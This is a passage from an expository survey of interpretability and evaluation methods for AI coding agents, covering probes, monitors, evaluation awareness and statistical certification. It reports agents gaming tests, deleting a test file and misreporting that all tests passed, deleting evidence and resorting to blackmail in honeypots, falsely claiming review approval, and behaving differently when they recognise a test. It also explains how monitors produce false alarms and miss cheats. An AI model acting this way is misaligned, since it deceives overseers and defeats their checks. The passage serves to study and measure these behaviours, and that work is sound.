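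*Breaking Bad* (2026) looks for an earlier warning sign, an internal state associated with the task going badly. Its probe needed no examples of cheating. When researchers told models how many times their fix had failed the tests, the probe's reading rose with that number. It did not rise with the number of seconds the tests had taken, so larger numbers alone cannot explain the effect. Steering experiments linked this state causally to reward hacking, which would help explain why the coding agent edits the test after several failed repairs and not at the start. Vaid observed something similar in teams, where seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, even though there was no cheating to see.

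For the mechanist, reading activations during the run is more promising than predicting the whole run from its beginning. The number of failures is part of the agent's history, and the activations reflect it before the agent cheats. But a reading of "going badly" after the second failure doesn't show whether the third attempt will succeed.

### Rereading the state at every step

A mechanist can take a new reading at every step instead of making long forecasts. Each reading reflects the trajectory so far, including any accepted cheats and failed tests. In the arithmetic example, a perfect probe would show the second agent's deviation rate jumping from 1% to 20% after its first deviation. If a monitor stopped the agent at that point, the expected number of deviations would fall from 23.5 to 0.87.

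This largely answers the contextualist's complaint that a reading leaves out history, as long as someone is there to act on the reading. Threshold-based steering, which Meek and colleagues used to reduce cheating, can work automatically. They developed it on coding tasks and found that it also reduced reward hacking in ordinary language tasks, but they left its use in teams of agents to future work.

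Detecting an agent's first deviation can be too late to prevent harm. In Lynch and colleagues' fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 sent notices to 11 investors before it refused anything, and they could not have been recalled after a later reading of its internal state. A monitor would have to detect the intention before the model acts. One-step predictions like Wilhelm and Kao's matter for this reason, but they are still far from perfect.

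False alarms also add up over a long task. Ruan and colleagues note that two checks that each let through 98% of good runs may together let through only 96%, if they stop different runs. Over 200 steps, a monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would interrupt 87% of honest runs if the alarms were independent. False alarms probably cluster in the same runs, which would lower that share. The meaning of a reading may also change during the task, as it did for the factuality probe in long conversations, so a threshold set on early steps may be wrong for later ones.

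Better probes could reduce all of these problems, but they could not reveal what is in a file the agent has not yet opened. Someone with the weights can prepare for this by running copies of the agent with different versions of the file and checking what each copy does. These perturbation tests are only as good as the choice of files. A company's forecast of how its agent will behave over 200 steps therefore also depends on how often its tests are wrong, whose work the agent will see and what happens when the agent cheats.

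## Behavior under evaluation and what activations reveal about it

Running copies of an agent on staged projects shows how it would treat real projects only if it responds to both in the same way. Many models now recognize evaluations, and some behave differently when they do. A model has evaluation awareness when it represents, in words or only internally, that it is being evaluated. If a coding agent leaves a project's tests alone only when something in its context suggests an evaluation, its clean record shows only a disposition to leave them alone under that condition, which is rare in ordinary use.

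Suppose an agent never cheats on tasks it takes for evaluations and cheats on 8% of other tasks. If it recognizes 80% of the evaluators' tasks as tests, it will cheat on 0.2 × 8% = 1.6% of them. If it mistakes 0.3% of real tasks for tests, it will cheat on almost 8% of its users' tasks.

Mechanists hope that activations can help evaluators get around this problem. Evaluators who can detect a model's awareness of being tested can discount the results it affects, and if they can also remove that awareness, they can observe how the model behaves without it. But the activations are also recorded during a test, so contextualists doubt that they depend on that context any less than the outputs do.

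### Tests and real use

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. During long tasks, the agents came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations.

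Telling an agent the objective of an evaluation changed its results substantially, while telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. The correct objective and an incorrect one shifted results in opposite directions. The gap between evaluation and production was also widest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model's belief about what a test measures may therefore matter more than whether it recognizes the test. For example, an agent that finds a notice forbidding edits might think the evaluators want to see whether it can get past obstacles.

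A smaller experiment seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a honeypot, a scenario that gives a model a chance to misbehave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the experiment doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 cheated less because it knew it was being tested or because it knew what the test was for. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

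Across all the honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice has the impression that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often. A low cheating rate on honeypots may not carry over to tasks that don't look like honeypots.

Awareness of being evaluated can also make behavior worse. BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers. If the model had thought the question came from a user, it would have had no reason to look for an answer key.

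Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% when told the situation was real, and 13.2% when told a grader would assess the response. These two statements have opposite implications about whether the request is a test, but they reduced compliance by almost the same amount, perhaps because both suggest that the answer matters. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few mid-sized models, by 30 percentage points in one of them.

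The effect of a test depends on the model, the task and what the model thinks the testers want, so these experiments don't support a simple correction, such as assuming that every model is somewhat worse than its test record. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, who may sense what an experimenter hopes to see and provide it. The late version of o3 followed its grader's wishes, whether the grader wanted honesty or a finished task, which suggests that reinforcement learning can produce something like this in models.

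### Awareness that stays out of the transcript

A model that recognizes a test may not mention it, so its transcript can look just like that of a model that noticed nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6 with their verbalizer, a model that describes activations in words. For each transcript, they had the verbalizer describe the activations at 50 random tokens from Opus's responses. They counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if another model judged that at least one description referred to an evaluation.

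In one of the tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail Kyle, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbalizer's text described the situation as a constructed scenario designed to manipulate the model.

In ten of 16 evaluations of safety and ability, more than 5% of transcripts counted as showing that the model was aware of being evaluated. In seven of those ten, the model never expressed this awareness in words. For comparison, the researchers applied the method to 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It flagged two, and in both the users were designing evaluations.

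Nobody can check these results against what the model represented, so the researchers made changes that should raise or lower its awareness of being evaluated. The awareness measured by the verbalizer rose when they steered the model toward evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. They also used a model to rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several of the differences were within the noise.

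The rewriting is better evidence than the steering, which mostly shows that the verbalizer can read a vector that researchers have added. But neither check makes the score an absolute measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. A low score also doesn't rule out awareness, since in the blackmail evaluation the verbalizer found less awareness than the model expressed in words. One reason is that reading 50 tokens can easily miss a brief remark in a response thousands of tokens long, but the verbalizer often found no awareness even at the tokens next to such remarks.

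In 2026, Anthropic used the verbalizer on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. The transcripts came from automated audits, in which another model invents a scenario and plays the people in it. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, the researchers read the activations just before each of the model's turns. In 7.6% of turns, they found signs that the model was aware of being evaluated, though it usually didn't say so. They found ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns from Claude Code, they found signs of this awareness in seven, or 0.3%.

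This difference is large, but the two sets of transcripts differ in more than whether they are tests. The audits that produced the most unspoken awareness of being tested involved shutdown, great autonomy in high-stakes situations, or evidence of wrongdoing, all of which are rare in everyday coding. Anthropic acknowledges that real situations with stakes this high might produce more false signs of awareness. A separate probe, built from prompts that did or didn't describe a situation as a test, agreed only weakly with the verbalizer about which turns showed awareness.

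One training transcript from Mythos Preview closely resembles our coding agent's case. The model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion. Its visible text never mentioned grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens. One of these, just after the deletion, described a worry about being penalized for deleting tests.

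If those descriptions are right, the model cheated despite being aware of a grader, but Anthropic did not test whether this awareness affected its behavior. The prompt told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so the verbalizer may have been partly repeating the prompt. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. They attribute the absence of a grader feature to the autoencoder's limitations.

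Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test cause and effect in a simpler case. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the verbalizer's text so that even numbers earned a penalty, and used the edit to steer the model, as they had with the rhyming couplet. This increased odd answers much more than steering with a random vector did. In this case, an unspoken representation of the reward influenced the answer.

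The newest results concern Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two share the same underlying model, as the 5.1 versions did. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made. According to figures quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

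These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns and uses a different method. cheema objects that the new card gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The 43% doesn't measure this effect, because a model that suspects a test when it refuses to help with fraud might have refused anyway. Measuring the effect requires changing the model's awareness and observing what the model does.

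### Recognizing a test or only its format

Researchers need to know that they have found a model's awareness of being tested before they try to change it. Benchmark questions usually look different from ordinary requests. They may offer multiple choices, use stock phrases or be tidier than a real user's message. A probe that separates tests from real use might respond only to these features.

Nayan and colleagues gave 37 open models 500 transcripts and had them judge whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions improved its AUC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger improved it by about 0.07.

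They then used a collection of prompts from a 2026 study by Devbunova that varies format and purpose separately, so it includes benchmark-style prompts from real use and casual prompts from evaluations. The best AUC fell to 0.622. The AUC for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491 and for Gemma 2 9B from 0.676 to 0.508, both about the same as guessing. Both had been classifying prompts by format, and had labeled nearly every prompt that looked like a benchmark as an evaluation.

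Probes can have the same problem. According to Nayan and colleagues, Devbunova found that probes trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, mainly track the format of the prompt. Probes trained on pairs that separate format from purpose did pick up a real signal about purpose. Noël similarly found that the directions such probes use depend heavily on the wording used to build them.

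In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau built their direction from 16 pairs of short prompts instead of benchmark questions. In each pair, the model was talking to a real user in one prompt and to an AI evaluator in the other. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. In all six open models they studied, it separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the chats and questions also differ in format, so the score doesn't show how much of the separation is due to their purpose.

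For two of the models, the researchers compared versions saved during training. The distinction was already present before the models had any training as assistants, and it became clearer after the first stage of that training. A model can learn what benchmark questions look like from web text, so the early signal may reflect only that knowledge and not a recognition that the model is being tested.

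The same doubt applies to part of the verbalizer's results, because in some tests of ability Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted descriptions that only matched the task to a known benchmark's format. The doubt applies less to the blackmail scenario, where the description referred to manipulation.

Internal awareness can also have little connection with what a model writes. When Heidari and colleagues gave the models 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. The correlation between the probe's reading and how openly a response referred to a test was always below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than with a random direction. A strong correlation would have been hard to find, since all the prompts came from one benchmark and few responses mentioned tests. Steering toward evaluation still made the models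 refer to tests more, raising the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore cause a model to talk about tests, even though its normal readings hardly predict when the model will.

Nayan and colleagues found a similar gap in the opposite situation. Rewriting prompts could make a model worse than chance at judging whether it was being tested, while probes still separated tests from real use almost perfectly (AUC above 0.98). Their activation work focused mainly on two small Gemma models. Across their experiments, only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was significant, which is a good reason to distrust any single awareness score.

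### Suppressing the representation

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an attempt to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated and observe how it then behaved. Anthropic tested the model on 100 invented honeypots, and it misbehaved in none of them. But more than 80% of its responses mentioned that the situation looked like a test, so its good behavior might have depended on recognizing this.

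The researchers assembled 14 vectors that might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder. Four of these had become more active on misalignment tests as training went on, including one the researchers labeled "fake or suspicious content". They found the other six less systematically, for example by checking which features were active when the model mentioned a test. The remaining four vectors came from pairs of prompts, for instance a prompt in which the assistant is being tested and another in which it is talking with a user.

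They also exaggerated what set Sonnet 4.5 apart from its predecessor, Sonnet 4. For every possible next token, they combined the two models' scores:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Setting α to 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, and setting it to −1 gives Sonnet 4. One honeypot contained emails that gave the model a chance to alter or delete files for its own benefit. Sonnet 4.5 began by analyzing the business decision in the emails. With α at 1, the response began by noting that the scenario seemed designed to pressure the model into manipulating information. The researchers concluded that Sonnet 4.5's scores contain information about evaluation awareness even where the model is unlikely to express it.

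They then steered the model away from each of the 14 vectors in turn, at every token. Steering away from any of them made the model mention tests less often, and steering away from some made it misbehave. The table shows the results for three sets of scenarios. A dash marks a figure missing from the card's account of these experiments.

| Scenarios | Responses mentioning a test, no steering | Misbehavior, no steering | Misbehavior, most effective vector | Misbehavior in Sonnet 4 |
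|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one honeypot, a compliance scan was about to uncover misconduct by Sonnet 4.5, and a maintenance window allowed the model to delete the evidence without leaving a record. The model normally refused to delete anything and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the difference between its activations in testing and in conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the evidence. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal.

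Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also steered with ten random features. These reduced mentions of testing less and never led to misbehavior. This is a good control for the other autoencoder features, which had the same strength, but a weaker one for the vectors from pairs of prompts, whose strengths varied. The 8–9% figure is the largest of 14 results on only 100 prompts, and most of the results were between 0% and 5%, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

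Anthropic considers other explanations. The steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, or put it in a mode where it takes every action the scenario offers without considering whether it should. The model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when models misbehave without steering. A vector might also combine evaluation awareness with something about ethics. The researchers think this is less likely because the prompt pairs don't refer to good or bad behavior.

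Steering alone cannot show that these features affect the model when nobody interferes, so the researchers examined 1,000 ordinary responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 that occasionally misbehaved. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted better than chance which ones would be misaligned, even from activations on the prompt alone. But the prediction was weak, so most of the variation in the model's behavior must have other causes.

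Suppression had a larger effect on that earlier version, which in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behavior partly by making it more aware of tests and partly in other ways. The effect doesn't require a plan to deceive the testers, since recognizing a test might remind a model of its principles.

In longer audits, suppressing some vectors made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, but it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one audit, it trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that this violated policy, so it still represented the rule it no longer followed.

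An early version of Mythos Preview responded similarly. When Anthropic suppressed vectors for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed, misbehavior increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. The effects on deception, power-seeking, and self-preservation were limited. The random vectors in this experiment came from pairs of unrelated sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

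Other models may respond differently. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* steered several open reasoning models toward and away from test awareness, and the effect on their safety varied by model.

### A state that deployment may never produce

The mechanist sees Sonnet 4.5 as a case in which looking inside a model revealed a disposition that its outputs had hidden. The model had a perfect record on the honeypots, and running them again would have given the same result. Suppressing representations related to testing or fakery showed that some of this restraint depended on them. Recognizing a test seems to have masked a tendency to misbehave, and the suppression partly removed that mask.

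But a test with suppression still differs from real use. The convenient maintenance window and the incriminating emails are still in the model's context, and suppression only weakens the suspicion they would normally raise. In real use, the suspicion might be absent because there is nothing suspicious to see. Perhaps no text would ever put the model in the altered state. If so, the 8–9% shows what the weights can produce under interference, like the overstepping clinician that other researchers brought out by steering, and a user can learn little from it about what to expect.

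Suspicion also has uses outside tests. An agent that reads email should notice when a message is fake, and the feature for fake or suspicious content may help it do so. Suppressing that feature might make the agent gullible in general, which would fit the finding that it mostly complied with harmful instructions. The comparison with random features cannot rule this out, because most of those features have nothing to do with caution.

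Suppression and direct measurement also seem to give opposite results. If awareness improves Claude's behavior, Claude should behave worse in real use than in tests, but Hsu and Arnesen found that their six models behaved better in real use. Both results may be right, since the honeypots tempted a model to do something plainly wrong, while OpenAI's agents had to work out how to respond to a restriction and often misunderstood what was being evaluated. Still, an evaluator with only suppression experiments might have wrongly guessed that OpenAI's agents would behave worse in real use.

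A useful further experiment would be to suppress the same vectors in transcripts of real use, where awareness of being tested is rare. If a vector represents only that awareness, suppressing it should change almost nothing. If the agent starts to follow instructions in fake emails, the vector also supports ordinary caution, and some of the misbehavior in the honeypots probably came from losing that caution.

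The other test is to make the honeypots more realistic without steering, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with other prompts, and compare the results with those under suppression. If misbehavior rises in the same scenarios and by about the same amount, the steered model is a good stand-in for an unaltered model without evaluation awareness. If the realistic versions produce no misbehavior despite an equal drop in measured awareness, suppression has created a tendency that the model doesn't otherwise show.

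Anthropic thinks that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough, and that evaluators also need to see it act normally in fully realistic situations. For common decisions, such as whether to respect a restriction on a file, a developer can compare tests with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. Opportunities to destroy evidence or sabotage research are too rare for this comparison, so a developer has to rely on staged scenarios that the model may recognize, or on an altered model that may not behave like the one in use.

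## What a probe result or a test record can certify

Before releasing a coding agent, a developer has to turn probe readings and test records into claims about what it will do. Certifying such a claim means supporting it with evidence, within a known scope and margin of error. For example, a developer might certify with 95% confidence that, on bug-fixing tasks sampled from one company's projects, the agent edits tests without permission in fewer than 0.1% of runs. The claim "the agent is honest" would be too vague to certify.

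The table compares the two kinds of evidence for six claims about the agent.

| Claim | Internal reading | Test record |
|---|---|---|
| Present state: it represents the test as wrong | Needs a probe that works in this kind of context and does better than a classifier that sees only the text. Fails if the probe tracks something that merely accompanies the property | Needs behavior that only this state would produce. Fails because different states can lead to the same act |
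| Next act: it is about to edit the test | Needs a reading from before the act and a probe trained to predict it. Fails through false alarms when the act is rare | Needs many reruns from the same point. Fails in a live task, where there is no time for them |
| Behavior in a named context | Needs the probe's error rates in that context. Fails if the direction changes its meaning there | Needs repeated runs in that context and a reliable grader. Fails if the runs are few or the agent recognizes the test |
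| Behavior across deployment | Needs a monitor on live tasks and an estimate of how common the behavior is. Fails if false alarms swamp true ones | Needs a sample of real tasks, or tests sampled like them. Fails when users bring other kinds of task |
| Absence of a disposition to cheat | Needs a probe known to find the disposition when it is there. Fails if nothing shows in the activations until something triggers it | Needs many runs in contexts that would bring it out. Even then, it only limits the rate in those contexts |
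| Function of the edit | Needs readings taken while the edit's consequences vary. Fails if taken once, since a correction and a cheat can look alike | Needs runs that change one consequence at a time. Fails if it only counts edits |

For the function of an act, both approaches depend on the same experiment, in which researchers change what the act achieves.

### The path not taken

Reading even a simple fact from activations takes many controls. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B small puzzles with two possible first moves, A and B. Each move led to a reward through a series of randomly labeled states, and the prompt listed the rules for getting from one state to the next. Sion wanted to know whether the activations just before Gemma's answer contained information about the path it was about to reject.

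In the preregistered test, a probe had to pick a state on the rejected path from six candidates in both versions of a puzzle. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while independent random guesses would succeed on about 2.8%. A simple baseline that used only features of the text and Gemma's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

The probe's failure does not show that Gemma fails to represent the rejected path, because the probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly. Sion then built a better probe, which represented each candidate by Gemma's own activations for its label, and it succeeded on about 69% of pairs. However, only two states were possible at that depth, so identifying the one on the chosen path was enough to find the other by elimination. A control that did this succeeded on 82%.

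Sion's matched-world test rules out this shortcut. The rejected path now forks, with a reward on one branch and a dead end on the other, and the matched puzzle swaps them. Gemma's choice and the candidates stay the same, and the activations that represent the candidates are bit-for-bit identical. A decoder that used only this information would give the same answer in both puzzles and be right in just one. To do better than 50%, the probe needs information from the activations just before the answer.

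The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.18). But it passed two sensitivity checks, picking out a state on the chosen path from 12 candidates 88.6% of the time and identifying how the chosen path continued 75.6% of the time. In an earlier run, it scored only 39.9% on the first check, and Sion treated that run's null result as inconclusive.

Even the later result is exploratory, and Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 groups of puzzles would have only a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as two percentage points. When the rules that differed came earlier in the prompt, so that the candidates' activations could reflect them, the probe was right 70.3% of the time.

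The chance level was also hard to establish. Sion first planned to count a pair as a success when the probe got both puzzles right, with 25% as the chance level. But a probe with no information about the paths that always gives opposite answers to the two puzzles gets both right half the time. In simulations, such a probe passed the original test every time, so Sion changed the test before collecting the data.

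Sion draws four principles that all apply to the coding agent. A correct choice does not show which process produced it, so an honest repair does not show whether the agent also considered editing the test. Decoding a possible future from a model does not show that the model worked through it, so a probe reading of "edit the test" does not show that the agent weighed that plan. Researchers can decode information that the model does not use. When a probe finds nothing, the result applies only to that probe on that kind of task, and the model may still contain the information.

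### What averaged words can do

A probe may also succeed because of which words a text contains, regardless of how the model processed them. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by replacing models' activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words that tend to appear near it. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each name, sentence or story by the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order, and trained the same kinds of probe that earlier studies had used on language models.

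Much of the decoding still worked. The averaged vectors separated sentences about pain from closely matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. They also distinguished twelve emotions, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, in stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion or use a synonym. The stories could still include details that usually accompany an emotion, such as funerals and empty chairs for grief.

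For places and historical figures, Barenholtz also used fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between people or towns with the same name. These predicted the year of a person's death with an R² of 0.80, about the same as Llama-2-7B's activations (0.82). For the coordinates of places, they reached 0.79, compared with about 0.90 for Llama, and their median error was 2,448 kilometers, compared with Llama's 758. The language models were also better at telling pain from intense positive experiences. Barenholtz therefore concludes only that successful decoding is not enough to show that language models have internal models of the world, not that they lack them. Static embeddings cannot be used to test findings from steering or behavior.

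Transcripts of cheating agents probably also contain distinctive words, such as "hardcode" and "workaround". A developer who trains a cheating probe on them should check how well a classifier does with the words alone. If the classifier does as well as the probe, a monitor could read the transcript instead. Activations are worth the extra trouble when they contain information that the text doesn't, as when a model detects a test but its output doesn't mention it.

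### From correlation to cause

Researchers' descriptions of what they have found inside a model often go further than their evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is refusal:

- If activations at some layer predict refusals, then refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not follow that the layer computes refusal.
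- If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. They may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may disappear when someone invents a new way to trick the model.
- If the model complied with a particular harmful prompt, researchers may be able to say which change would have made it refuse. Extending that answer to other prompts requires a causal model of the mechanism.

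In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its experiments. Some readers take verbs like "encodes" to imply a causal role, while others take them to imply only a correlation.

Suppose a developer removes a direction associated with cheating, and the agent then stops cheating on every test. This shows that removing the direction was enough to stop the cheating in those tests. The developer still cannot certify that the agent has lost the disposition, because it might have another route to the same behavior that the tests did not bring out.

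How researchers interact with a model also affects what they can find. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, but bringing a magnet close reveals the difference. Contextualists would say much the same about dispositions, since the magnet provides the condition under which the filing's magnetic disposition appears.

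### Ninety-five true alarms and 999 false ones

Even a probe that has passed all these controls can give mostly false alarms if the behavior it detects is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the cases in which an agent is about to cheat and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. If the agent cheats in 1 of every 1,000 cases, then out of 100,000 cases:

- 100 involve cheating, and the detector catches 95 of them
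- 99,900 do not, and the detector raises a false alarm in 999 of them

The detector raises 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are right, or about 9%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the detector's sensitivity, f its false-positive rate and b the base rate, which is how common the behavior is.

Researchers often test probes on sets in which half the examples show the behavior. On such a set, 99% of this detector's alarms would be right. Zhang found that agents seriously tried to evade monitoring in around 2% of real coding sessions, for instance by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved their work. At that rate, about two-thirds of the detector's alarms would be right. The developer couldn't learn of this drop from the detector's AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the base rate.

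Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Eleven false alarms for every true one may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the task to a second check, but probably not if it stops the agent or counts as evidence of dishonesty in a report. The absence of an alarm is more informative in this example, since only 5 of the 98,906 cases without one involve cheating, but that number is low mostly because cheating was rare to begin with.

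### No failures in 3,000 runs

A clean test record also supports a numerical claim. If an agent cheats with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cheating in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below about 0.1%, because an agent with a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

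That limit still allows up to 1,000 cheats in a million tasks. To bring it down to one in a million, the developer would need three million clean runs, which is impractical for tasks that take an agent hours.

The limit applies only to contexts sampled in the same way as the tests. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, so a limit based on solitary agents would have been badly wrong for teams. A developer who knows that users will run agents in teams can test teams too, but more runs cannot make up for a kind of context that the sample leaves out.

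The calculation also assumes that the grader notices every cheat. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in agents' trajectories. AISI improved this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but warns that it may still miss cases, so its rates are lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check every successful cheat its own tool detected, which removes false alarms but cannot find cheats the tool missed. If a grader catches only 60% of cheats, a clean record of 3,000 runs puts the upper bound on the true rate at about 0.17% instead of 0.1%.

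### Twenty-five scenarios

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, is a good test of how far such a record extends. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's average cheating rates are based on 25 scenarios from 11 environments, and that the agent attempts each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

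The scores for 20 models run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap this large between models in the same scenarios is strong evidence that their dispositions differ, at least in contexts like these. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because each score is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, just above that interval.

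An average also may not show how cheating is distributed across scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would face a rate 25 times the published average. Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating was widespread, because it had to cheat in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8%, even if it cheated in every run of some of them.

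Suppose another agent never cheated in 3,000 runs, 120 in each of 25 scenarios. Repeated attempts at one scenario reveal little about a different one, so for a claim about new kinds of task, the number of independent trials is closer to 25. This puts the upper limit on the agent's cheating rate at about 11%. (The rule of three gives 12%, since it is slightly too high for small samples.) A limit of 0.1% would require all 3,000 runs to be independent. The agent might therefore reliably cheat in one of every nine kinds of task, and running the same scenarios more often would not lower that limit.

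Even the 11% figure is valid only if the scenarios are a random sample of the work users will give the agent, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote them. The researchers keep the test items private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also prevents customers from checking how closely the items resemble their own projects. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so customers can start with those closest to their own work.

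Claude Fable 5.2's results show how much the choice of contexts matters. The model scored 4.1% on the tracker but cheated in 34% of runs in peralice's honeypot experiment. Both figures may be accurate for the contexts they came from.

A record of real use avoids some of these problems. Zhang's 8,600 sessions came from people doing their own work, so nobody had to guess which tasks they would bring. But the sessions cover particular users and agents over a particular period, and a language model again did the grading.

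### Predicting some answers from others

If nothing connected a model's behavior in one context with its behavior in another, testers would have to try every context separately. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) looked for such a connection using only what models wrote. Models received 500 cases of each of three tasks: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, identifying the secret werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

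For every case, the researchers asked 16 questions. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, for instance that a certain player was the werewolf. The other 13 asked for a decision that depended on it, such as whether to vote against that player or accept a bet. The researchers then assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, z, lay behind all 16 answers. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

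log odds of "yes" = α + β · log(z / (1 − z))

where α and β depend on the question, and β is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For example, if a model's answers suggest that it gives a patient a 30% chance of kidney disease, it should order a test when told to do so above 20%, but not when told to do so above 33%.

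For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. They remained accurate when the researchers estimated the formula in two of the three areas and applied it to the third, or when they presented the same decision as a bet rather than a threshold. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions depended more on how the question was framed. For the most capable models, asking only for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

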